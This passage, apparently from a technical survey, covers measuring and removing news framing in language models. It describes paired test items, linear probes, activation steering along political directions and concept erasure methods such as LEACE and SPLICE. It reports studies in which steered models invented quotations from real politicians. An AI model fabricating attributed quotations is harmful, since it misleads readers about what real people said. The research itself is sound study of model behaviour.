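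The reversal rate may also underestimate how much framing the models removed. They had to write a version with minimal framing, which need not look like the original. Six facts can appear in 720 orders, and several of those orders might be reasonably balanced. A rewrite in one of them would score low if the test counted only a return to the original order.

This objection is less convincing for evaluative words. If GLM-5.2 replaced "rose" with "soared", any neutral rewrite should drop "soared", whatever word it used instead. Yet the reversal rate for evaluative words was also below 0.08 for all three models. The models were told that they needn't restore the exact original wording, but the paper doesn't explain what counted as undoing an edit. If "increased" didn't count as a reversal of "soared", the score would be too low here as well. People could settle this by comparing the altered article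 with the rewrite and reporting whom each one favored.

The test also treats the unaltered news articles as free of framing, so it counts any problem reported in them as a false alarm. But their writers also had to decide what to put first. Kimi reported a problem in 75 percent of these articles and was probably oversensitive, but some of those reports may have been right.

A score of 0.84 for factual preservation is also hard to interpret, because the measure matches words and numbers. "Unemployment rose from 5 to 8 percent" and "unemployment fell from 8 to 5 percent" have almost all the same words and numbers, but the second reverses the fact. A correct paraphrase such as "412 jobs ended with the closure" might lose points for using different words. So the score doesn't mean the models got 16 percent of the facts wrong, and it could miss errors that matter.

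As evidence about removing a frame from a model, this is limited mainly because the frames came from the input. GLM-5.2 added them to the articles on request, and the other models tried to remove them. This measures a form of framing competence, but it doesn't show how any of the models would frame a story unprompted, or whether training could change that. None of the three was the strongest model available in 2026, and a stronger one might reverse more of the edits.

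### Building paired items for Harrow Point

The two Harrow Point stories would need some work before they could serve as test items. The jobs story would fail under the rules of the inversion test because its first sentence, "A port authority vote has put 412 people at the Harrow Point coal terminal out of work," makes a causal claim that is not among the six facts. The stories also differ in word choice, agency and order all at once.

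A better set would start from the six facts and a version of the story that reports them without evaluative words. The experimenter would then write a jobs version and a health version that change only the order, and another pair that changes only the wording. Causal claims, moral judgements and recommendations would each get their own pair. The experimenter could then compare the scores to test whether causal interpretation is the hardest to remove.

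Next, the experimenter should change a fact within each frame, choosing one that can change without making the rest of the story implausible. Cutting the workforce from 412 to 40, for instance, would make the rise in unemployment hard to explain. Changing the dust reading after the closure from 9 to 13 micrograms per cubic meter is safer, since the air would still be slightly cleaner than before.

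That gives four stories. Suppose a model reads each one in a separate conversation and rates the port authority's decision from 0 (clearly wrong) to 10 (clearly right), with these made-up results:

| Story | Dust fell from 14 to 9 | Dust fell from 14 to 13 | Drop in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Health | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Reading across a row shows the effect of the fact, and reading down a column shows the effect of the frame. Under the weighting model, if the value of the dust reading changes by the same amount in both stories, the health frame gives dust three times as much weight as the jobs frame. If the rating had dropped by the same amount in both rows, the frame would have shifted the judgement without changing the weight on dust.

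Such a result might also occur because the health story convinced the model that each microgram of dust does more harm, which would be a change in belief. To check, the experimenter can ask the model after each story how dangerous a reading of 14 is. The experimenter should also ask factual questions, including one that the model can't answer by copying a number, such as how much shipments fell between 2014 and 2022 (about 56 percent). The answers should be the same under both frames and change only when the facts do.

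All of this measures how the model responds to other people's frames. To measure how the model itself tends to frame the facts, the experimenter would give it only the list of facts, ask for a three-sentence summary, and record which fact comes first and which are left out. Models may follow the order of the list, so the experimenter should use six versions, with each fact appearing once in every position. If the lost jobs still come first in nearly all the summaries, their position in the list is not the reason.

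The experimenter needs to test many closures, because putting the jobs first might be a sensible choice for Harrow Point. Some should be closures where the jobs clearly matter little. If a plant had laid off four people and the dust nearby had fallen by half, a model that still opened with employment would be showing a habit. It also helps to vary who is asking, because a disposition should not depend on the user. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026) describes a procedure that takes a current news event, sends models prompts that specify different identities, and flags cases where the framing changes for human review.

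People who don't know which condition a summary came from should score it, at least until a classifier has matched their judgements on these items. Asking them simple questions works better than asking them to name a frame. Frermann and colleagues had annotators answer yes or no to questions such as whether a story suggests a solution or mentions financial losses. Agreement across 13 such questions was modest (alpha of 0.52), so each summary would need several readers.

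The same items can measure competence if the experimenter asks the model for both a jobs version and a health version of the six facts. The model should be able to write both, and readers should be able to tell them apart. The experimenter would run all these tests before and after any attempt to remove the disposition, and would keep the test items separate from any paired prompts used for training.

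Harrow Point is invented, so a model's only information about it comes from the prompt. This makes the facts easy to control, but these items can't show whether removing a frame damages facts stored in the weights. To test that, the experimenter has to ask about real closures that appear in the model's training data, without supplying the facts in the prompt.

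## Finding a frame's direction in a model and steering along it

Ratings and summaries can't show whether a model stores values and weights separately, because a model that stored only their products could give the same answers. Researchers can look for more direct evidence in the model's activations, usually by searching for a direction, a line in activation space along which some property varies. If a model had a direction for the jobs frame, stories about lost jobs would produce activations further along it than stories about public health. Moving the activations back along that direction might then weaken the frame without changing the facts.

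### How to find a direction

Suppose a researcher has two stories about each of 200 closures, one written as a jobs story and the other as a health story, with the same facts in both. The researcher runs all 400 stories through a model and records the activation at one layer for the last token of each story. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and inspect, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

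The researcher then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. A common kind, logistic regression, computes a score *s* and turns it into a probability:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

probability of the jobs frame = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list with one probe weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its probe weight and adding the results. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorizing the stories. The researcher then tests the probe on closures that were not in the training set.

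The list *w* is also a direction. As *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) explains, it is perpendicular to the probe's boundary between the two classes, so moving along it is the shortest way across. A simpler method, called the difference of means, finds a direction without a probe by subtracting the average activation for health stories from the average for jobs stories.

A probe and a difference of means can give quite different directions. Suppose the first number in an activation rises with both the jobs frame and the size of the plant, and the second rises only with the size of the plant. A probe can read the frame accurately by subtracting the second number from the first. But adding the probe's direction to an activation would also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with the frame. The difference of means would leave out the second number, because both versions of each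 story describe the same plant. It would read the frame less accurately but might change it with fewer side effects.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

To steer a model, a researcher first scales the direction to a length of one, which gives *v*. Adding it moves every activation by the same amount:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes toward the jobs frame and a negative one toward the health frame. Projecting the direction out, also called ablation, removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

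*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

A program makes the change at a chosen layer while the model writes, and later layers compute from the altered list. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the model's weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the program stops. A lasting effect requires changing the weights, such as those of the political neurons that Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*.

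Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (6, 5) for jobs stories and (2, 2) for health stories. The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so *v* is (0.8, 0.6). A new story has the activation (5, 5).

| Change | New activation | Position along *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Add *v* with α = −2 | (3.4, 3.8) | 5 |
| Project *v* out | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

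The average jobs story lies at 7.8 along *v* and the average health story at 2.8. Projecting the direction out moves the new story to 0, well past the average health story. A researcher could instead move it to the midpoint, 5.3, but that assumes a story halfway between jobs and health is neutral.

Projection also changed both numbers. If the second number helped the model recall the dust reading, changing it might impair that recall. Researchers have therefore developed projections that protect other information.

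### The strict father and the nurturing parent

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) looked for frames rather than political slant. They chose two from the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that people think of the nation as a family, so their ideas about good parenting shape their politics. The strict father frame presents authorities as responsible for discipline and order, and the nurturing parent frame presents them as caring and protective. Both are broader than the jobs and health frames because they aren't tied to a particular issue.

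Asghari and Nenno first used causal tracing, a method for finding where in a model a piece of information affects the answer. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the start of a sentence about how misbehavior is met in a named frame. The model continued with punishment for the "strict father" frame and with empathy for the "nurturing parent" frame. They saved the activations from these runs, then replaced the frame's name with random noise, which made the model's answer incomprehensible. With the noise still in place, they restored one saved activation at a time, for one token at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back.

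It came back at the last token of the frame's name in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. This suggests that the model retrieves information about the frame in the early layers and moves it to the end of the prompt around the middle layers.

Because the prompt names the frame, the experiment traces knowledge about the frame, not a disposition to use it. A model with no tendency to favor strict discipline could still finish both sentences correctly. To trace a disposition, a researcher would need a prompt that describes an event, such as a rise in shoplifting, without mentioning any frame, but then it would be unclear which words to replace with noise.

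The second experiment comes closer to testing for a frame that nobody has named. Asghari and Nenno trained probes at layer 17, near the start of the later region where restoring an activation had worked. One probe separated strict father texts from control texts that evoked neither frame, and another did the same for nurturing parent texts. Each group had about 39 texts, with a fifth held out for testing. To prevent memorization, they limited each probe to five of the activation's 4,096 numbers, and then to one.

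| Frame | F1 on held-out texts, five numbers | F1 on held-out texts, one number |
|---|---|---|
| Strict father | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Nurturing parent | 0.88 | 0.88 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that labeled every text "strict father" would score 0.67 if there were equal numbers of strict father and control texts. Each test also used only about 16 texts, so a single mistake changes the score noticeably.

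Asghari and Nenno warn that the probes may rely on shortcuts, such as detecting "punishment" in one group and "care" in the other. Every strict father text contained the word "father", and "discipline" appeared 22 times. Paired stories would be a harder test here too. For example, two stories could have the same father and late-arriving daughter and differ only in how they treat discipline.

In the same study, Asghari and Nenno asked five models for passages from the Bible or science fiction that evoked a given frame. About a third of the passages with the right frame contained invented details, which suggests that competence with a frame doesn't depend on accurate recall of the source.

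Asghari and Nenno did not try to steer either frame, although they suggest it as future work. The evidence on steering comes from work on political slant.

### From lawmakers' votes to their tweets

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three models with about 7 billion weights to write statements from the perspective of 552 US politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the output of each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. They trained a probe on each head's output to predict the politician's position on a scale from liberal (−1) to conservative (1). Political scientists calculate these positions from votes in Congress.

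The best probes ranked the politicians left out of training well, with correlations of about 0.85 in all three models. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes didn't do well just because they were flexible enough to fit any labels. Nonlinear probes did about equally well, which supports the idea that linear probes capture most of the information a probe can read.

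The same probes also predicted analysts' slant ratings of 400 news outlets, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, so they had captured something more general than a list of politicians' scores.

Kim and colleagues then added the directions to the attention heads while the models wrote short essays on nine issues. The essays became more conservative when pushed right and more liberal when pushed left. The correlation between the strength of the push and the essay's slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for Mistral and Vicuna. GPT-4o rated the essays, and its ratings closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The strongest pushes produced incoherent text.

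*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used political language instead of votes. Its data were 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, each labeled with the author's party. Tam ran the tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a probe at every layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones.

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes were close to 0.5 in the first layer, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and improved slightly after that. At layer 18, the probe's direction reached 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out of training. The difference of means reached only 0.715. Tam does not mention keeping each politician's tweets entirely in either the training set or the test set, so the probe may partly be recognizing individual writers.

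Tam interprets the gap between 0.945 and 0.715 as evidence that the model represents party along several dimensions. That may be right, but a probe can also beat the difference of means by canceling out irrelevant variation, as in the plant size example. In that case, part of the probe's direction would have nothing to do with party, and steering along that direction would change other things too.

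So the direction that is more accurate for reading is not necessarily better for steering. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered with the difference of means, citing earlier work that had found it more effective than probe weights. Steering this way shifted models' answers to the Political Compass Test in five languages. *CogBias* (2026) describes a similar technique for reducing cognitive biases in two larger models, each with about 70 billion weights.

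### Steering along the party direction

Tam steered at layer 18 because the party direction was stable by that layer and enough layers remained for the change to affect the output. The test used 150 prompts, mostly the beginnings of sentences on contested issues. For each one, Tam either removed the party direction or pushed the activations left or right along it by 15 to 30 percent of their length. The paper prints results for five of these prompts, and this table summarizes those results.

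| Prompt | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicare for All would" | Be a step back for patient care | Give everyone fairer, more effective care | Be a "nightmare for taxpayers", according to a Republican congressman |
| "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" | Help low-paid workers but raise labor costs | Raise earnings for about 41 million workers | Cost the average family about $1,200 a year |
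| "Repealing Obamacare would" | Cause a public health crisis | Be "reckless", according to Harry Reid | Raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions |
| "Packing the Supreme Court would be" | A disaster for democracy | A "grave threat", according to Barack Obama | "A power grab by Trump", followed by an argument that 13 justices would be constitutional |
| "Bernie Sanders represents" | Vermont in the Senate | The progressive wing of the Democratic Party | "The radical left" |

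Tam identifies three kinds of change. In the first two rows, the model reverses its stance. In the third, it opposes repeal under both pushes but in different registers, quoting a politician when pushed left and citing medical associations when pushed right. The model also invents evidence. Tam could find no source for the quotations attributed to Congressman Mo Brooks and Obama. The people are real and the model usually matched them to the correct party, which makes the inventions more believable.

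Some results in the table also don't fit the intended directions. Pushing the model right led it to oppose repealing Obamacare, which Republicans had spent years trying to do. The model opposed adding Supreme Court justices when pushed left, and when pushed right it argued that adding them would be constitutional. The party direction evidently affects what the model writes, but these examples don't show that it moves the model's stance predictably.

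Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text either. The completion about Sanders was neutral, but the one about Medicare sounded conservative and the one about repealing Obamacare leaned left. Tam suggests that the model's general leftward lean may be spread throughout its weights, that the model may represent party along more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild what ablation removed at layer 18. A simpler possibility is that ablation doesn't move the activation to a neutral point. It sets the activation's position along the direction to zero, which is neutral only if zero happens to lie midway between the parties.

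Steering also changed the model's answers to some prompts without obvious political content. When asked what the American Dream means today, the model discussed the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered left and an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour*, a conservative podcast, when steered right. Its answers about which car to buy and the best energy source for a home hardly changed. Tam concludes that the direction matters mainly for culturally loaded questions.

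We can't conclude much from these results without controls. Tam does not report what the model wrote without steering, what happened after equally large pushes in random directions, or how many of the 150 prompts produced the intended change. Without the unsteered completions, we can't tell whether steering caused the invented quotations. Many of the prompts look like the beginning of a news article, which could lead a small model to invent sources anyway. When Tam removed the direction for the Supreme Court prompt, the model still invented a byline with a real commentator's name and a date. Tam also tested only one model, and acknowledges that larger or newer ones may represent party differently or be harder to steer this way.

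### Party is not a frame

Tam also broke the party direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features. Of the ten features that mattered most for predicting party, five each responded almost exclusively to one party's tweets. One responded to Republican criticism of the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights.

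Those features combine what the parties talk about with how they talk about it, so the party direction has the same topic confound as many frame classifiers. It may also correspond poorly to any particular frame. A Republican and a Democrat from a coal town might both present the Harrow Point closure as being about jobs, while two Democrats, one from a miners' union and one from an environmental group, might disagree about whether it concerns jobs or health. Removing the party direction could therefore leave the jobs frame in place.

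Finer political dimensions help with part of this. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single left–right axis with four, including one from economic equality to free markets and another from civil liberty to authority. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, then used those statements to find directions in eight models. Their probes generalized better to new kinds of statements than a probe trained on a single left–right axis.

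They also found that the directions can overlap unexpectedly. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, one method gave nearly the same direction for economic equality, which they class as left-leaning, and authority, which they class as right-leaning. The similarity between the two directions was 0.85 at that layer, where 1 means identical, and −0.17 at layer 28. Steering toward equality at layer 8 might therefore also have made the model more authoritarian.

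Even four dimensions describe positions rather than frames. Someone can oppose an inheritance tax because it hurts family farms or because the money was already taxed. Both objections belong at the market end of the economic dimension, but they define the problem differently. Questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test have the same limitation, because whether a model agrees with a statement doesn't show what it would emphasize in a summary.

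Tone is a confound for probes too. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative sentiment, and that changing it affects the model's output. A probe for the jobs frame might find this sentiment direction instead if the training stories aren't matched for tone.

### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

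A successful probe shows only that an activation contains some information. The model may have computed that information for another purpose or may never use it. When asked directly, for instance, Tam's model correctly named a tweet's party only 64.4 percent of the time. Tam suggests that the model uses the rest of the information implicitly, in its framing, tone and choice of sources, but the probe can't establish this. Many tweets also give no hint of party, which lowers accuracy more than it lowers AUC.

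Kim and colleagues found a clearer gap between where political position can be read in a model and where steering works. In Vicuna, the attention head that best predicted politicians' positions was in layer 24 of 32. But they report that steering the middle-to-last layers had almost no effect, while steering the early-to-middle layers worked. By the later layers, the model may already have used the information to choose its words, so the information would still be readable there but no longer affect the output.

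Steering can also work in one task and fail in another. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied Kim and colleagues' method to Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B and tested the resulting directions on three tasks.

In one task, the models labeled 240 political statements as liberal or conservative. When Zhang steered Llama-2 left, it labeled most statements conservative, as if judging them from a position further left. When steered left, Llama-3.1 labeled more statements liberal at most settings. A developer who tuned the method on one model could therefore make the other worse.

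In another, the models predicted whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. They almost always predicted that liberals would vote for Biden, and steering had little effect on this. Predictions for conservatives barely changed in Qwen, moved as expected in Llama-3.1, and moved the opposite way in Llama-2. Zhang suggests that models represent voting separately from political language, or that later training makes them harder to steer on elections.

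Another possible explanation is that steering changes a model's disposition but not its knowledge. The voting prompt states the voter's ideology, so a model can answer from its knowledge of liberals and conservatives, whatever its own lean. If steering changed the model's judgement of bias but not its knowledge of how liberals vote, it would have the effect that someone removing a frame should want. But Llama-2's results for conservatives don't fit this explanation.

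The third task is the closest to framing. Zhang asked Llama-2 to rewrite the same 240 statements in neutral language and had GPT-5 judge the results. Steering left made more of the "neutral" versions lean left, and steering right made more lean right. One original statement called for respecting privacy while making all students feel safe. The left-steered rewrite added a "struggle for justice and equality" against "systemic oppression". In Entman's terms, steering changed the definition of the problem and supplied a cause, even though the instruction was to remove bias.

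A model may also use the information internally without any effect on its output. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about raising taxes on the rich to help the poor, and steered its activations toward the political right. In the middle layers, "negative" became a leading candidate for the next word, but in the last two layers "subject" replaced it, beginning a reply that the question is subjective. A researcher who looked only at the answer would have concluded that steering failed.

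A failed attempt at steering doesn't prove that a model has no direction for a frame, because steering works better for some concepts, prompts and layers than for others, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out. The reasons for this variation are not well understood. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says it is unclear precisely why steering methods work at all.

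### Does steering change emphasis or beliefs?

In Tam's minimum wage example, steering along a frame's direction changed factual claims that someone could check, which shouldn't happen if a frame only changes how much weight each consideration gets. Steering one way produced a study showing gains for 41 million workers, and steering the other way produced one showing a cost of $1,200 per family. Two accurate studies could in principle support both figures, in which case steering would only have changed which evidence the model selected. But an invented quotation can't be explained this way, because there was no real quotation to select.

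This doesn't show that frames and facts are inseparable in the model. Tam's prompts supplied no facts, so the model had to find or invent some to finish the sentence. The party direction also encodes much more than a frame, including who belongs to which side.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Persona Perspectives*. They trained probes on statements about uncontroversial facts, such as who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to detect whether Llama 3.1 8B represents a statement as true. They then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the same probes.

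The probes remained highly accurate on ordinary facts, although the accuracy of one of the three kinds fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona. Their readings on controversial claims changed with the persona. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, one probe gave a median probability of truth of 86 percent without a persona, 98 percent with the liberal persona, and well below 50 percent with the conservative one.

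So a change of perspective left most plain facts in place but altered how the model represented claims that divide the parties, including some with checkable answers, such as whether massive fraud occurred in the 2020 election. This fits the suspicion that frames and facts are easiest to separate for dates and names and hardest for contested interpretations. But a political persona includes beliefs as well as emphasis, so it may change more than a frame would. The probes may also have detected what a conservative would assert rather than anything resembling the model's own belief. And because the perspective came from the prompt, the experiment didn't test a disposition in the weights.

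Kozlowski and colleagues also found that personas change how concepts relate to one another. Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal persona, as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona. Without a persona, there was almost no relationship. When they steered along one concept, such as soft versus hard, the model's ratings on others shifted too, and the persona affected how much. Steering along a direction found with a neutral prompt might therefore have different side effects when someone asks the model to write for a union newsletter. The subtitle of *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) describes a similar problem with reducing bias: "Targeted Bias Reduction Can Exacerbate Unmitigated LLM Biases".

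### Controls for a steering experiment

Paired stories like those about Harrow Point would let a researcher test these explanations separately. The researcher would find a jobs direction from one set of closures, then steer along it while the model summarized the facts of other closures.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Any large push disrupts the model | Push equally far in random directions | Random pushes change the summaries just as much |
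| The model would have written the same thing anyway | Collect several unsteered answers to each prompt | Slant and invented quotations are equally common without steering |
| The direction represents topic or tone | Match the pairs for both, and remove the sentiment direction first | The effect of steering disappears |
| The model doesn't use the information | Remove the direction and check which fact comes first | The probe fails, but the summaries stay the same |
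| Steering changes beliefs | Ask factual questions during steering | The answers change along with the emphasis |

People should score the summaries blind and count fluent and incoherent answers separately, because a model that can no longer write a proper sentence will also stop using the frame. Some of the factual questions should again be about real closures.

The researcher could also test the weighting model directly by repeating the dust-reading test, steering along the jobs direction instead of using a framed story. If the direction encodes only weights, steering should change how much the dust reading affects the model's rating of the port authority's decision, but not its answers about the reading or how dangerous it is. If the model also describes the dust as less dangerous, the direction encodes part of the belief, and shrinking the direction would distort what the model reports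 about the air at the school.

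## Erasing a direction while protecting the facts that overlap with it

How much removing a frame distorts a fact depends on the angle between their directions. Suppose one direction in a model's activations represents the health frame and another represents the dust reading at the school. If the two are perpendicular, a researcher can delete the first without changing the second. If the model learned about dust mostly from health stories, they probably aren't perpendicular.

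### What removal costs

Call the frame direction *v* and the fact direction *u*, and scale each to a length of one. Their overlap *r* is their dot product, which is also the cosine of the angle between them:

*r* = *u* · *v*

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. It can be high, as it is between Hu and colleagues' directions for economic equality and authority (0.85).

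Projecting out *v* is also called orthogonal removal. It takes away the part of *u* that lies along *v*, which is *rv*:

*u*′ = *u* − *rv*

The squared length of what remains is

*u*′ · *u*′ = 1 − 2*r*² + *r*² = 1 − *r*²

For example, let *v* be (1, 0) and *u* be (0.6, 0.8), so that *r* = 0.6. Removing the frame sets the first number in *u* to zero, leaving (0, 0.8). A later layer that measures the dust reading along the original *u* would then get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64 percent of the old signal. We can't tell from the geometry whether the model would report less dust or just become less sure of the number.

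There is a way to avoid this loss. Orthogonal removal treats everything along *v* as frame, including the part that the fact put there. An oblique projection also moves activations along *v*, but subtracts only what the fact doesn't account for:

*h*′ = *h* − (*c* · *h*)*v*, where *c* = (*v* − *ru*) ÷ (1 − *r*²)

With *r* = 0.6, *c* is (1, −0.75). If a story's activation contains two units of the frame and three of the fact, it equals 2*v* + 3*u* = (3.8, 2.4).

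| Method | Amount subtracted along *v* | New activation | Length of the fact's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal removal | 3.8 | (0, 2.4) | 2.4 |
| Oblique projection | 2 | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 |

The oblique projection removes exactly the two units of frame and leaves the fact unchanged, but it can enlarge other information in the activation. For example, one unit of information at a right angle to the frame, (0, 1), becomes (0.75, 1), which has a length of 1.25. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that any linear map that deletes *v* and keeps *u* must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1 ÷ √(1 − *r*²).

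| Overlap *r* | Squared length left by orthogonal removal | Smallest possible amplification if the fact stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | Separation is impossible |

When *r* is 1 or −1, the frame and the fact share a single direction, so any change that sets one to zero also sets the other to zero.

Protecting several facts is harder than protecting one. If the six facts about Harrow Point had perpendicular directions, and each overlapped with the frame by 0.4, the squared overlaps would add up to 0.96. Keeping all six intact would require an amplification of 1 ÷ √0.04, or 5. A frame that overlaps modestly with every fact it organizes could therefore be harder to remove than one that overlaps strongly with a single fact.

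The oblique projection can also leave information about the frame. Its result, (1.8, 2.4), still has a component of 1.8 along *v*, which comes entirely from the fact. If dust readings appear mostly in health stories, a probe could use that component to guess the frame. Samanta and colleagues note that when two features are statistically dependent, preserving all of one may preserve information about the other.

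### LEACE and the smallest edit

In practice nobody knows *u* and *v*, so erasure methods use labeled examples to estimate what to remove. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a linear method that several later ones build on. The method requires the edited activations to have zero covariance with the label. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the label is 1 for health stories and 0 for jobs stories, zero covariance means the two groups have the same average activation.

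The paper proves that this is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. The main idea is that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so two groups with the same average activation get the same average score.

Many edits meet this condition, and LEACE uses the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the part that covaries with the label, and then undoes the rescaling. The result is usually an oblique projection, chosen to keep the overall change small rather than to protect any particular fact. If the dust reading accounted for little of the variation among the training stories, LEACE could damage it badly while changing the activations little on average.

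One test used short biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. Researchers erased gender from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained a classifier to predict profession from the result. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap between how often it recognized men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. So most of the information about profession survived, even though some professions are much more common among women than men.

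### SPLICE and the choice of what to keep

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second requirement. Its method, SPLICE (renamed SPLINCE in the published version), takes a label *z* for the concept to erase and a label *y* for the information to keep.

| Method | Covariance with *z* after the edit | Covariance with *y* after the edit |
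|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Zero | Unconstrained |
| SPLICE | Zero | Same as before |

Like LEACE, SPLICE makes the smallest edit that meets its requirements. For Harrow Point, *z* would be the frame and *y* the dust reading. The two requirements conflict if the frame and the reading covary with the activations along the same line, which is again the *r* = 1 case.

Holstege and colleagues point out that earlier methods often degrade useful information along with the unwanted concept. They tested SPLICE on occupations, with gender as the concept to erase, and found that it damaged the main task less than earlier methods. Another test, on Llama models, is closer to the problem of frames. It distinguished gender stereotypes from factual gender. For example, associating nurses with women is a stereotype, but associating queens with women is part of knowing what "queen" means. Both associations make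 "she" a more likely next word, so erasing everything that makes "she" more likely would remove the fact along with the stereotype. SPLICE can treat the stereotype as *z* and factual gender as *y*.

This is good evidence that a linear edit can target an unwanted association while protecting a related fact. It applies only partly to frames, because the meaning of "queen" is a much simpler fact than the cause of a plant closure, and a pronoun is a much simpler output than a news summary. The researcher also has to label whatever needs protecting. SPLICE would preserve the dust reading if it were labeled, but wouldn't be guaranteed to preserve unlabeled facts, such as the shipments or the size of the workforce.

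### When the choice of projection stops mattering

SPLICE's advantage disappears if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without regularization (a penalty on large weights). In the two-number example, orthogonal removal turns every activation into (0, *b*), and the oblique projection turns it into (0.75*b*, *b*). Both outputs depend only on *b*, so a classifier free to choose any weights can get the same score from either by rescaling.

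Holstege and colleagues prove this in general for projections that delete the same directions. LEACE, SPLICE and an older linear method called SAL delete the same directions when they erase the same concept, and differ only in the subspace they project onto. The difference returns with a penalty on large weights, because recovering a signal that the projection has shrunk requires larger weights.

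A newly trained classifier can adapt to an edited representation, but the language model's layers after the edit have fixed weights, which were trained with the dust reading at its usual place and strength. SPLICE should therefore help most when a researcher edits a finished model and doesn't train it further. If a developer erased the frame and then fine-tuned the later layers, the model might recover even from a cruder projection.

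Refitting can also bring back some of the bias. *LEACE* refitted its profession classifier on edited activations from which no linear classifier could predict gender. The profession classifier's accuracy rose from 77.3 to 78.1 percent, but the gap between men and women widened from 0.084 to 0.158.

### Overlap varies between models

The overlap between a frame and a fact belongs to a particular model, so a researcher has to measure it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, do this by erasing one concept with LEACE and checking how well a probe can still read another:

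interference = 1 − (probe's improvement over guessing after erasure ÷ its improvement before)

If a probe for the dust reading beat guessing by 0.50 before the frame was erased and by 0.40 afterward, the interference would be 0.2, the share of that advantage lost. This measures the damage from an actual edit, which the angle between two directions does not.

Pont and Garth then trained a transformation that reduced the interference before erasure. Across datasets and erasure methods, this raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points, while about as much of the unwanted concept remained readable as without it.

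A developer could also reduce overlap during training. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes a model's features toward being perpendicular. In one test, the researchers replaced one animal with another inside the model. The model with the strictest penalty then answered 72.5 percent of questions correctly, compared with 62.8 percent for a model without the penalty. This result comes from a single setting, and replacing an animal is very different from changing an interpretive frame.

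Some models seem to have less of this overlap to begin with. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erased gender from several language models' representations of biographies. This reduced accuracy on professions less with Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B than with the older BERT and GPT-2. When the method used profession labels, the loss with DeepSeek was mild even after complete erasure. They conclude that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned and is "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". This is encouraging, because a frame and a fact that appear together in the news may overlap less in a stronger model.

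What gets erased also depends on the training examples. Akbari and colleagues erased dialect from tweets while trying to keep their sentiment, and varied how strongly the two were correlated. In one version, 80 percent of the happy tweets but only 20 percent of the sad ones were in African-American English. The more lopsided the sample, the more sentiment the erasure removed. An eraser trained on ordinary coverage of plant closures would have the same problem, which is another reason to use paired stories that contain the same facts.

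### Hidden features and deleted features

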